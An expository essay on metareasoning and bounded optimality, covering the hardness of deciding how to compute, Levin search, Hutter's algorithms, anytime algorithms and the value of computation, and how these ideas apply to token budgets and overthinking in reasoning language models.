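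In another version, a robot has to decide where to dig. It gets 5 for finding gold at site A, 3 for silver at B, 2 for copper at C, 1 for not digging and nothing for an empty hole. The chance of success is one in eight at A and one in two at both B and C. The robot has 5 units of time. Testing B takes 3 units, and testing A or C takes 2. The tests at B and C are always right, while the test at A is right 14 times in 15. The best plan is to test B first, then test A if B has silver and C if it does not. In general, deciding which option to examine first is NP-hard, even if each option needs at most one test with two possible results.

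In Conitzer and Sandholm's third version, an agent can choose among several tests to find out what state the world is in. This problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory and any amount of time. They say their results are not an argument against metareasoning, because the results are for the worst case and particular cases may be easy.

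*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) considers agents such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching, which has to decide at each moment whether to keep planning or to act on the plan it has. Lin treats each combination of a situation in the world and an internal state of the planner as one state of a larger problem, so 50 situations and 1,000 internal states would give 50,000 states. Lin proves that solving the larger problem takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner to the end. However, the method in the proof starts by running the planner to the end, which leaves no planning time to save. The larger problem also takes longer to solve than the original one, so the rover would have to decide how long to spend on it. Lin concludes that optimal metareasoning is impractical and turns to approximations.

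van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, discuss a similar objection in cognitive science. Critics of rational explanations of behavior point out that the calculations can be intractable, meaning that they would take far too long for any realistic mind. Some defenders reply that people do not perform these calculations and only behave as if they did. But some process has to produce the behavior. If no fast process gives the optimal answer in every case, people cannot behave optimally in every case, whatever goes on in their heads.

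This difficulty remains when the optimal use of limited resources replaces perfect rationality as the standard, because Conitzer and Sandholm's problems are about using limited resources optimally. A bounded-optimal program runs within the machine's limits by definition, so an agent that has one can behave as if it had solved the problem of choosing a program. The difficulty then lies in explaining how the agent came to have that program.

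### Choosing once for many uses

One explanation is that someone or something else chose the program in advance. Testing the three programs was not worthwhile for a single task, because the 10 seconds it took lost 10 points and the better choice raised the average score by only 7. Over two tasks the gain is 14 points, which exceeds the loss, and over a thousand tasks the loss is only a hundredth of a point per task. The time spent deciding whether to test also becomes negligible. The regress still has infinitely many levels, but the designer can be careless about the higher ones without losing much on each task.

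This works well for Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter, where the letters keep coming and the designer can find the best sequence of networks quickly. It works less well when tasks change, because a program chosen for earlier tasks may do poorly on new ones. Learning and evolution have the same limitation. Evolution also selects for reproduction, which may differ from what the agent wants.

No number of uses can justify an exhaustive search through a large class of programs. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ programs of 300 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and most useful programs are much longer. Spreading the computation over many uses can justify a long search for a better program, but it gives no reason to expect the search to find the best one. Russell and Subramanian's learning theorem guarantees a nearly optimal program, but only within their class of fixed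 sequences.

### A standard for judging programs

Another reply is that the theory defines which programs are good but does not require the agent to work this out. Similarly, the shortest route through fifty cities is well defined even if nobody can find it, and a driver could still take it by chance.

Thorstad judges actions separately from the ways people decide on them. He imagines someone who needs a hotel room for a conference and books the first one that costs under $150, is within five miles, has three stars and includes breakfast. She passes up an excellent $100 room six miles away and ends up in a barely adequate one. Thorstad holds that she did not choose the best room but may have used the best way to choose one. Her method can also be the best one even if she never compared it with others.

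He rejects the suggestion, which he attributes to Jon Elster, that satisficing stops the regress. A satisficer still has to set an aspiration level and decide in what order to look at the options, and people often deliberate about both.

This reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but it has limits. An engineer can use the standard to compare two programs on a sample of tasks, but not to decide where to look for a third. An economist who wants to predict behavior also needs a reason to think that people come close to the standard.

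### Settling for a good program

Finding a good program can be much easier than finding the best one. In the digging problem, the best plan earns about 2.28 on average. Testing B and then C, whatever the first result, earns 2.25. Without tests, a robot can earn at most 1.5, by digging at B. The simple plan gets about 96 percent of the benefit of testing, and nobody has to work out how the second test should depend on the first.

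Some cases are easy to solve exactly. If each extra hour spent on a city's delivery routes saved less than the hour before, the newspaper company could find the optimal plan by giving each hour to the city where it would save the most. Conitzer and Sandholm warn that real algorithms often break this pattern. Many need time to set up before they improve a solution, and some start improving it again when they switch methods.

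A good program is not always easy to find. For example, one opponent in the last section cooperated only with a player who solved a logical puzzle. No payoff between success and failure was possible, so finding a program that did even slightly better than failing was as hard as solving the puzzle.

### Running every program at once

An agent can also avoid choosing by running all the programs side by side. Leonid Levin described an efficient way to do this in 1973. His method applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a number or opening a safe. The programs are strings of bits, and no program's string may begin with the whole of another's. The search then goes through phases numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on:

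1. In phase *i*, take every program of at most *i* bits, starting with the shortest.
2. Run each program of length *l* from the beginning for 2^(*i* − *l*) steps, including the time to check any answer it gives.
3. If an answer passes the check, stop. Otherwise, go on to phase *i* + 1.

Each phase gives every program twice as much time as the phase before, and within a phase, a program gets twice as much time as one that is one bit longer. In a search with only three programs, suppose A is 1 bit long and never stops, B is 2 bits long and gives a wrong answer after 4 steps, and C is 3 bits long and gives the right answer after 8 steps.

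| Phase | Steps for A | Steps for B | Steps for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 (wrong answer) | 2 |
| 5 | 16 | 4 (wrong answer) | 4 |
| 6 | 32 | 4 (wrong answer) | 8 (right answer) |

The search takes 93 steps, while an agent that knew which program to use would have needed 8.

In general, suppose a program of *l* bits finds the answer in *t* steps. It succeeds in the first phase for which 2^(*i* − *l*) is at least *t*, so 2ⁱ is less than 2 × 2ˡ × *t*. The rule about strings ensures that phase *i* takes at most 2ⁱ steps in total, and all the phases up to it take less than twice that. If we ignore the work of switching between programs, the whole search therefore takes less than

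$$4\cdot 2^{\,l}\cdot t$$

steps. The slowdown is about 2 to the power of the program's length, and it does not depend on how large the problem is.

If a 30-bit program takes a thousandth of a second, a search that is 2³⁰ (about a billion) times slower takes about 12 days, and the factor of 4 could raise this to 50. A 100-bit program is shorter than 13 characters of ordinary text, but if it had the same running time, a search 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) times slower would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years, or roughly three billion times the age of the universe.

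Levin search can meet Russell and Subramanian's asymptotic standard because a machine faster by a fixed factor makes up for its slowdown, but that factor is enormous.

### Hutter's theorem and his bounded agent

In 2002 Marcus Hutter published an algorithm that avoids multiplying the running time by 2ˡ and does not need answers that are easy to check. It starts from any program that computes the desired function, however slowly, and divides its time among three jobs:

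- It spends 10 percent searching through proofs for ones that show that some program *p* computes the same function within a time limit *t*ₚ(*x*) on each input *x*.
- It spends 10 percent calculating these limits for the current input.
- It spends 80 percent running the program with the lowest limit found so far, and it starts again with twice as many steps whenever a run fails to finish.

Hutter proved that for every program *p* with such a proof, the total time is at most

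$$5\,t_p(x)+d_p\,\tau_p(x)+c_p$$

where τₚ(*x*) is the time needed to calculate the limit, and *d*ₚ and *c*ₚ do not depend on the input. The 5 comes from a factor of 4 for the repeated runs, divided by the 80 percent of the time spent on them. For large enough inputs with easily calculated limits, the algorithm therefore takes at most about five times the proven limit of any program, even one that nobody has thought of.

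The constants make this useless in practice. The algorithm finds *p* only when it reaches the proof, so *c*ₚ grows roughly as 2 to the power of the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, which is very short for a formal proof, this is about 10³⁰¹ steps. The constant *d*ₚ grows in the same way with the combined length of the program and the formula for its time limit. On an input large enough to make these terms unimportant, even the fastest program would run for far longer than the universe has existed.

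Hutter also used proofs to design an agent that acts in an unknown environment. His ideal agent, AIXI, considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and maximizes expected reward. No program can compute AIXI's actions. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes the bounded version, AIXI*tl*, as limiting the length of candidate programs and their computing time in each cycle, so it belongs to the limiting approach.

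Each candidate program in AIXI*tl* proposes an action and estimates its future reward. Before acting, the agent searches all proofs up to a set length and keeps only the programs it can prove never overestimate their reward. In each cycle, it runs them and takes the action proposed by whichever estimates the highest reward. Judged by these estimates, the agent does at least as well as any single program that meets the limits on length and computation time and has a short enough proof.

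If programs can be up to 100 bits long, AIXI*tl* may have to run up to about 2.5 × 10³⁰ of them to choose one action. At a millionth of a second each, this would take about 8 × 10¹⁶ years. The limits on time and length apply to each program and not to the agent that runs them all, so AIXI*tl* is not bounded-optimal for the machine it runs on. It needs a vastly faster machine than any of the programs would need alone.

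### Reusing earlier computation

These searches start from nothing each time, but real agents can keep what they have worked out. Sunehag calls stored information "work-reducing" if it lowers the minimum work needed to get the same result. For example, building a table of chess endgames takes a great deal of computation, but looking up a position in it takes little. Hashlife, an algorithm for simulating grids of simple cells, stores blocks of cells with what they turn into and reuses the result whenever a block recurs. Other researchers have trained a neural network on the values that a chess engine's search gives to moves, and the network plays strongly without searching.

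Reuse can greatly reduce the slowdown in Levin search. Suppose a new problem needs a 100-bit program, but 80 of those bits are a routine the agent stored while solving an earlier one. If the agent keeps about a thousand routines, it can refer to any of them with 10 bits. The program then takes only 30 bits, and the slowdown falls from about 10³⁰ to about 10⁹. The agent could make these short references possible by reserving half its time for programs that use the library. Other programs would then run at half speed, so a useless library would at most double the search time. Sunehag and Hutter studied how to design a machine on which the most useful programs are short.

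A search that uses a lot of computation does not always produce something reusable. Sunehag discusses a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, that OpenAI reported in September 2026. About 10,000 AI agents produced it in 88 hours, using some 130 billion output tokens. Sunehag argues that, however much computation went into such a proof, it improves human understanding only if it gives people ideas or methods that reduce their work on related problems. A paper posted the next day did use the theorem to prove a further result.

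Keeping every result also creates a problem, because more stored routines make later searches slower. With a million stored routines instead of a thousand, each name takes 20 bits instead of 10, and the search in the example takes about a thousand times longer. The agent therefore has to decide which results to keep. Sunehag compares the work of obtaining and maintaining a routine with the work it saves on later tasks. The agent can only estimate the work saved when it chooses.

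## Designing artificial agents that must ration time and memory

An agent that cannot find the best program can still control how long it computes. Researchers began building such controls in the late 1980s for robots, medical systems and game-playing programs. Language models that write long chains of reasoning before answering now need them too. Experiments on these models show which of the theory's lessons hold in practice.

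### Algorithms that can stop at any moment

A robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt may have two seconds for one object and ten for the next. Dean and Boddy used this example to introduce anytime algorithms in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988). The robot can suspend and resume such an algorithm with almost no overhead. The networks in the mail sorter were not anytime algorithms, because none gave an answer until it finished.

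If several objects are in view, the robot also has to divide its time among them. Suppose object A reaches the end of the belt after 3 seconds and object B after 5, and that each second of analysis adds this much expected utility:

| | 1st second | 2nd second | 3rd second | 4th second | 5th second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object A | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | – | – |
| Object B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

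Dean and Boddy's method works backwards from the last deadline. In the final two seconds, only B is left to work on, so B gets both, for a gain of 0.80. The robot then fills the first three seconds with the best remaining gains: 0.30 for one second on A, 0.20 for a third second on B, and 0.15 for another second on A. The total is 1.45. A robot that always worked on the object with the largest immediate gain would get only 1.40, because it would do work on B early that it could have done later.

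The method assumes that each extra second of analysis improves the answer by no more than the second before it, and never makes it worse. Dean and Boddy also ignore the time the robot takes to plan its schedule, which is reasonable when there are only a few objects.

Delay can change which answer is right, as well as how much that answer is worth. In the ventilator example, the patient should have a ventilator if the probability of lung failure is above 0.25. Horvitz and colleagues model the benefit of treating a patient with failing lungs as shrinking while she waits. If the utility of ventilating failing lungs drops from 70 to 40 before the program decides, the threshold rises to 0.40. A program that then arrives at a probability of 0.3 should withhold the ventilator, although it should have recommended one at the start.

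### The value of one more computation

Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, developed a formula for what a step of search is worth to a game-playing program. As with Horvitz's measure, the agent should compute only while the expected improvement in its decision exceeds the cost of the time. Let μₐ be the agent's current estimate of the expected utility of action *a*, and let μ′ₐ be its estimate after a computation that costs *c*. If the agent has to act straight after that computation, the computation is worth

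$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \mu'_a\big]-\max_a \mu_a-c$$

A computation that cannot change the agent's choice is therefore worth −*c*, however much the agent would learn from it.

An example adapted from Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, shows how this rule can go wrong. A program has to choose between a familiar move that wins half the time and a new move that wins either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. It can simulate the new move as often as it likes, at a cost of 0.001 per simulation. Its estimate for the new move depends only on how far simulated wins are ahead of losses:

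| Wins minus losses | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of winning | 0.400 | 0.444 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.600 |

The first simulation is worth running. A win raises the estimate to 0.556, and after a loss the program still has the familiar move at 0.5. The average is therefore 0.528, a gain of 0.028 before accounting for the computation it uses.

Suppose the first simulation is a win. A second would move the estimate to 0.6 or back to 0.5, and in neither case would the program do better with the familiar move. By the formula, a second simulation is therefore worth −0.001, so the program stops. But if the next two simulations were both losses, the estimate would fall to 0.444, and the program would gain 0.056 by switching to the familiar move. This happens with probability 2/9, so running a second simulation, and a third if the second is a loss, is worth about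 0.012. The time this takes is worth only about 0.0014 on average.

A program that looks one step ahead therefore runs a single simulation and earns 0.527. The best policy keeps simulating until wins and losses differ by 5. It averages about 14 simulations and earns 0.564 after a deduction for running them, more than doubling the gain from simulation.

The full definition of the value of computation avoids this mistake. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes it as the improvement the agent can expect if it performs the computation and then continues optimally, minus the cost of all those computations. To calculate this value, the agent has to know how to continue optimally, and planning its own computation is often harder than the original problem. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule favors another computation, the optimal policy does too, so the rule may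 stop too early but never too late.

The rule can also work well despite this error. Russell and Wefald called the one-step assumption "untenable in general", yet their program for the board game Othello soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that cannot affect the result. Both programs evaluated positions the same way, but Russell and Wefald's examined significantly fewer.

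An optimal agent can use more computation on a single decision than the decision is worth, but not on average. In the example, learning the new move's true rate would be worth 0.083, or 83 simulations, and Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal policy cannot exceed such a figure on average. An unlucky run can exceed it. If wins and losses keep alternating, the program's situation after 100 simulations is the same as it was at the start, so it has the same reason to continue. A designer who wants a guarantee on every run has to add a hard limit.

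Hay and colleagues also explain why methods designed for slot machines are poorly suited to choosing which moves a program should simulate. Each play of a poor slot machine loses money, whereas simulating a bad move usually takes no longer than simulating a good one. Programs that use these methods therefore simulate moves that seem weak too rarely, and the methods include no rule for when to stop simulating and act. Go programs of the time used such a method, and the rules that Hay and colleagues derived from the value of computation did better in their tests on Go.

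### Budgets, penalties and learned effort

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer, which can take thousands of tokens (words or parts of words). *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running such models, reports that raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort setting from 25 to 100 increases its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1 to 76.3 percent but uses about 2.5 times as many tokens. On a mathematics competition, its answers grow from 4,600 tokens to 11,400. If answers grew this much on all eight benchmarks, the higher setting would be worthwhile only for a user willing to use more than about 74,000 tokens to get one more right answer.

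The simplest way to limit reasoning is a fixed token budget, where the system cuts the reasoning off at a set number of tokens and asks for an answer. Operating systems set similar limits. Foster (2026) observes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that their resource bounds come from outside a process and that stopping is "never a decision to be weighed". Foster lists runaway resource use among the recurring failures of AI agents and argues that agents need budgets tied to the value of their goals.

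A length penalty corresponds to the charging approach. During training, the model earns a reward such as

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \lambda L$$

where the first term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *L* is the number of tokens and λ is the price of each. Average this over the training questions and the result is Halpern and Pass's expected utility of a machine, with the trained model as the machine.

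*Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) compares several ways of training a small model to reason more briefly. On one benchmark, the original model was right 83.2 percent of the time and used 4,882 tokens on average. Four existing methods reduced this to between 2,563 and 2,973 tokens, with accuracy between 80.4 and 82.0 percent. The most accurate of the four used 2,821 tokens, so it is a better choice than the original if saving a thousand tokens is worth more than about 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. The paper's own method reached 84.8 percent with 2,915 tokens. It is better than the original however one weighs tokens against accuracy, which means many of the original's tokens were not improving its accuracy.

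The penalty applies only during training, so the lengths the model learned do not adjust if computing becomes cheaper or a particular question matters more. Developers therefore often let the user choose how long the model reasons. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI's reasoning models accept an effort setting from "none" to "max", while two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, use their highest setting by default. This default suits users for whom tokens are cheap.

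Third, the system can choose its own effort, a form of metareasoning. GPT-5 sends each request either to a fast model or to one that reasons for longer. *When2Think* (2026) trains a single model to decide whether to reason at all. The Ares method sets the effort separately for each step an agent takes, and its developers report up to 52.7 percent fewer reasoning tokens with similar success.

*State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) gives a rule for when a language model should stop reasoning. At each step, the model compares the value of answering now with the value of reasoning for one more step and acting optimally after that. It stops when the first value is at least as high as the second. The paper presents this rule as optimal, which follows almost directly from how it defines the two values. The hard part is estimating the value of continuing, which a controller has to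 do from a four-number summary.

### Too much thought on easy problems

Some questions need more reasoning than others. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) finds that on a standard set of mathematics problems, the best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest. If half the questions came from each of these levels, a system that could tell them apart would need an average of 4,250 tokens per question, 43 percent fewer than one that allowed 7,500 for every question.

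Models often keep reasoning long after it stops helping. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measures this for six models on four groups of benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. By its measure, 41 to 74 percent of tokens were redundant, depending on the model. The share was highest, at 79 percent, on a set of mathematics problems where accuracy fell by only 1.8 percentage points. On difficult science questions, the share was 61 percent, but accuracy fell by 17 points. Wasted tokens and lost accuracy are therefore separate problems, and reducing one may do little to reduce the other.

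Some measures of waste depend on hindsight. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines the reasoning that a problem requires as the shortest opening stretch from which the model already gives the right answer. The model cannot use this definition to decide when to stop, because applying it requires having the right answer in advance. A lucky guess can also satisfy the definition. A model that guessed at random among four options at three points in its reasoning would be right at least once 58 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a single guess. Figures based on this definition are best read as an upper limit on what a real stopping rule could save.

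Agents that edit software can waste effort on reading as well as on reasoning. In *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, Yin and Feng (2026) describe an agent that spends several minutes rereading a website's files before changing two lines to replace one icon with another. They propose that the agent estimate which files a task needs, make the smallest change that might work, test it, and read more only if the test fails. In a simulator with 121 editing tasks, this method used 91 percent fewer tokens than the most reliable of the cautious strategies, and both succeeded every time. It reduced total cost by 16 percent compared with an adaptive strategy that also tried to retrieve only relevant material.

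The smaller figure is the better guide to what the method adds. Yin and Feng say that the simulator doesn't measure any deployed agent. They also tried the method with GPT-4o, an older model, on a real software library, where the excess reading was milder.

### Too little thought on hard ones

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models write very long chains of thought for simple problems and reason inadequately about complex ones. On a hard problem, a model can abandon its reasoning too soon and still write a long answer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues of "underthinking", in which a model drops a line of thought before developing it far enough. Incorrect answers used 225 percent more tokens than correct ones and switched between lines of thought 418 percent more often. If a typical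 correct answer took 4,000 tokens and two switches, an incorrect one would take 13,000 tokens and about ten switches.

Part of this difference is probably due to question difficulty, since harder questions lead to both more switching and more errors. If early abandonment causes some of the errors, a simple length penalty won't fix it, because it penalizes pursuing a promising idea as well as starting a new one. The figures show that models switch often but not how they value the next step, so we can't tell whether they are making the one-step rule's mistake of dropping an idea because its next step isn't expected to help.

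*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* compares successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. On 400 visual puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27 percent longer than their failed ones. Reasoning models showed the reverse pattern, with longer failed attempts. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the model result compares models that solved a puzzle with others that did not. On a set of relational problems, the reversal appeared only when the analysis fitted people and models together.

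Any solver that stops when it finds an answer and never gives up will spend longest on the problems it fails, so long failures do not by themselves show bad judgment. People's failed attempts were shorter on average partly because some people gave up early.

### One budget for many questions

A clearer test gives a model one token budget for several questions, so that tokens used on one question are unavailable for the others. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems. Each exam listed the point value of every question and the total number of reasoning tokens allowed. The models could answer in any order, skip questions and return to them later. Five were open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that the researchers ran themselves, and the other two were preview versions of DeepSeek-V4.

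The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. In 20-question exams, the number of tokens a question received had a correlation of −0.48 with its position, after allowing for difficulty, but only 0.11 with its point value. The five open-weight models did substantial work on 80 percent of the questions in the short exams but only 40 percent in the long ones.

A good plan would start with the questions that offer the most points per token. Suppose the first question is worth 1 point and takes 3,000 tokens, and the second is worth 15 points and takes 500. With 3,000 tokens in all, a model scores 1 point if it takes the questions in order and 15 if it skips the first. Fan and colleagues estimated points per token by having each model attempt each question separately with up to 40,960 tokens. In the ten-question exams with random point values, models chose the best questions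 no more often than chance. Models spent about a third of all tokens on questions that the same model had failed even with the large budget.

The order of the questions affected scores as well as effort. When easy questions were worth the most and came last, the two DeepSeek models scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the same questions came first. Asking models to plan their budget made them spread their tokens over more questions, but the point values still had almost no effect on how they divided the tokens.

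Fan and colleagues also had the models solve each question separately, with an equal share of the budget. In five-question exams, the models scored 2.6 points higher on average with the shared budget. In 20-question exams, all seven models scored lower with it, by 5 points on average. Part of this drop may come from the confusion of handling many questions at once. Even so, a designer using models like these would do better to divide a tight budget outside the model, and could improve on equal shares with a method like Dean and Boddy's if the designer knew how much each question would gain from a larger share.

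### Context as memory

A language model's context window is the text it can take in at one time, including its instructions, any files it has opened and its own reasoning so far. When a task involves more text than the window can hold, the agent has to drop some of the text or replace it with a summary.

A language model's context window has far more possible states than the memory of Wilson's finite automaton. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 131,000 takes 17 bits, so a window of a million tokens has about 2 to the power 17 million possible contents. Wilson's automaton ignores weak signals because it has too few states to keep even a simple tally. A language model can write down a tally of a million signals in a few digits, so a shortage of memory would not explain its letting early evidence outweigh later evidence on a yes-or-no question.

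Keeping the right information matters more. Suppose an agent reads 27 signals, each with an accuracy of 0.6, in three batches of nine and records only which way each batch pointed. The batches contain 5, 5 and 0 high signals. The agent has recorded two batches for H and one for L, so it answers H. But the full record has 10 high signals and 17 low ones, which puts the odds at about 17 to 1 in favor of L. A running count of high signals would have taken hardly any more space than the three verdicts.

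For other tasks, no short summary is enough. An agent learning a parity function has to keep a large number of examples or else see exponentially many. An agent looking for a fault in a program may have a similar problem if the fault depends on details of several files and the agent can't tell in advance which details matter. Since the files are still on the disk, the agent can discard their contents from memory and open them again later, though this takes time. But a remark that a user made once, or a measurement that the agent can't repeat, may be lost for good if the summary leaves it out.

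*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tests an agent that explicitly decides what work is worth doing next and builds on earlier results while keeping its stored state from growing with the length of the run. With three leading models on four benchmarks, the agent did better than the alternatives in every matched comparison at the main budgets. It also kept improving at larger budgets, where direct control often levelled off. These results are encouraging for metareasoning, but the agent also used more of its budget, so better choices do not account for the whole gain. The experiments also do not show what is lost by keeping the state compact. Testing that would require giving the same agent the full record on some runs and the summary on others, then asking about details the summary omits.

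### What carries over

The advice to have a quick answer ready before attempting a slow one also works well for artificial agents. If a small attempt uses 1 unit of resources and a thorough one uses 10, an agent that starts small uses 1 unit every time and 10 more whenever the small attempt fails. On average, this uses less than always making the thorough attempt if the small one succeeds more than one time in ten. Yin and Feng's method works this way. It needs a reliable test, such as a suite of checks that the edited program has to pass, because without one the agent can't tell when the quick answer is wrong.

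Ignoring weak evidence is also sound advice because it saves time, which is the reason Halpern and Pass's agent does it but not the reason Wilson's does. An agent saves time by skipping a file of doubtful relevance, but a model with a large context window gains nothing by disregarding weak evidence in a file it has already read.

The theory shows that an agent running the best program available to it can be swayed by the order of its evidence, but this doesn't imply that every agent swayed by order is running such a program. The models in Fan and colleagues' exams could see every question and its value at the start, and still lost points by answering the questions in the order given.

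Most of the theorems assume that the designer knows how long each procedure takes and how good its answers are. This is rarely true of language models. In the comparison of six models, the amount of wasted reasoning varied a great deal between attempts, even when the same model answered the same question. Dean and Boddy's assumption that more thought never hurts also fails. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, one model was right 54.2 percent of the time when it wrote 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and 47.3 percent of the time when it wrote 12,000 to 16,000. Accuracy fell in much the same way when the researchers forced the model to keep going, which suggests that harder questions don't fully explain the drop. An agent whose answers can get worse should keep its best earlier answer, if it can recognise it.

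The theorems also assume that tasks keep coming from the same distribution. *Exstill* cites work showing that models trained to reason on general tasks perform worse on financial problems. A policy for allocating effort may transfer just as poorly, so a model that learned how long to think about mathematics problems may not have learned how long to think about medical or legal ones.

### Where the link is only an analogy

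Many papers on recent systems cite this theory without using its results. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), about an agent that operates graphical interfaces, states more explicitly than most that it borrows the "benefit–cost perspective" of metareasoning as a rationale for its design. It also mentions a difference that weakens the comparison. In Russell and Wefald's theory, a computation changes only the agent's beliefs and the time left, but when this agent uses a tool to gather information, the tool may also change the world, for example by clicking a button that deletes a file. The theory's formula for the value of a computation does not cover such side effects.

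The same caution applies to calling a trained language model bounded-optimal. Training with a length penalty pushes a model toward higher reward, but no theorem establishes how close it gets to the best performance possible on the same hardware. The small model whose outputs became both shorter and more accurate with further training was evidently some distance from that optimum beforehand.
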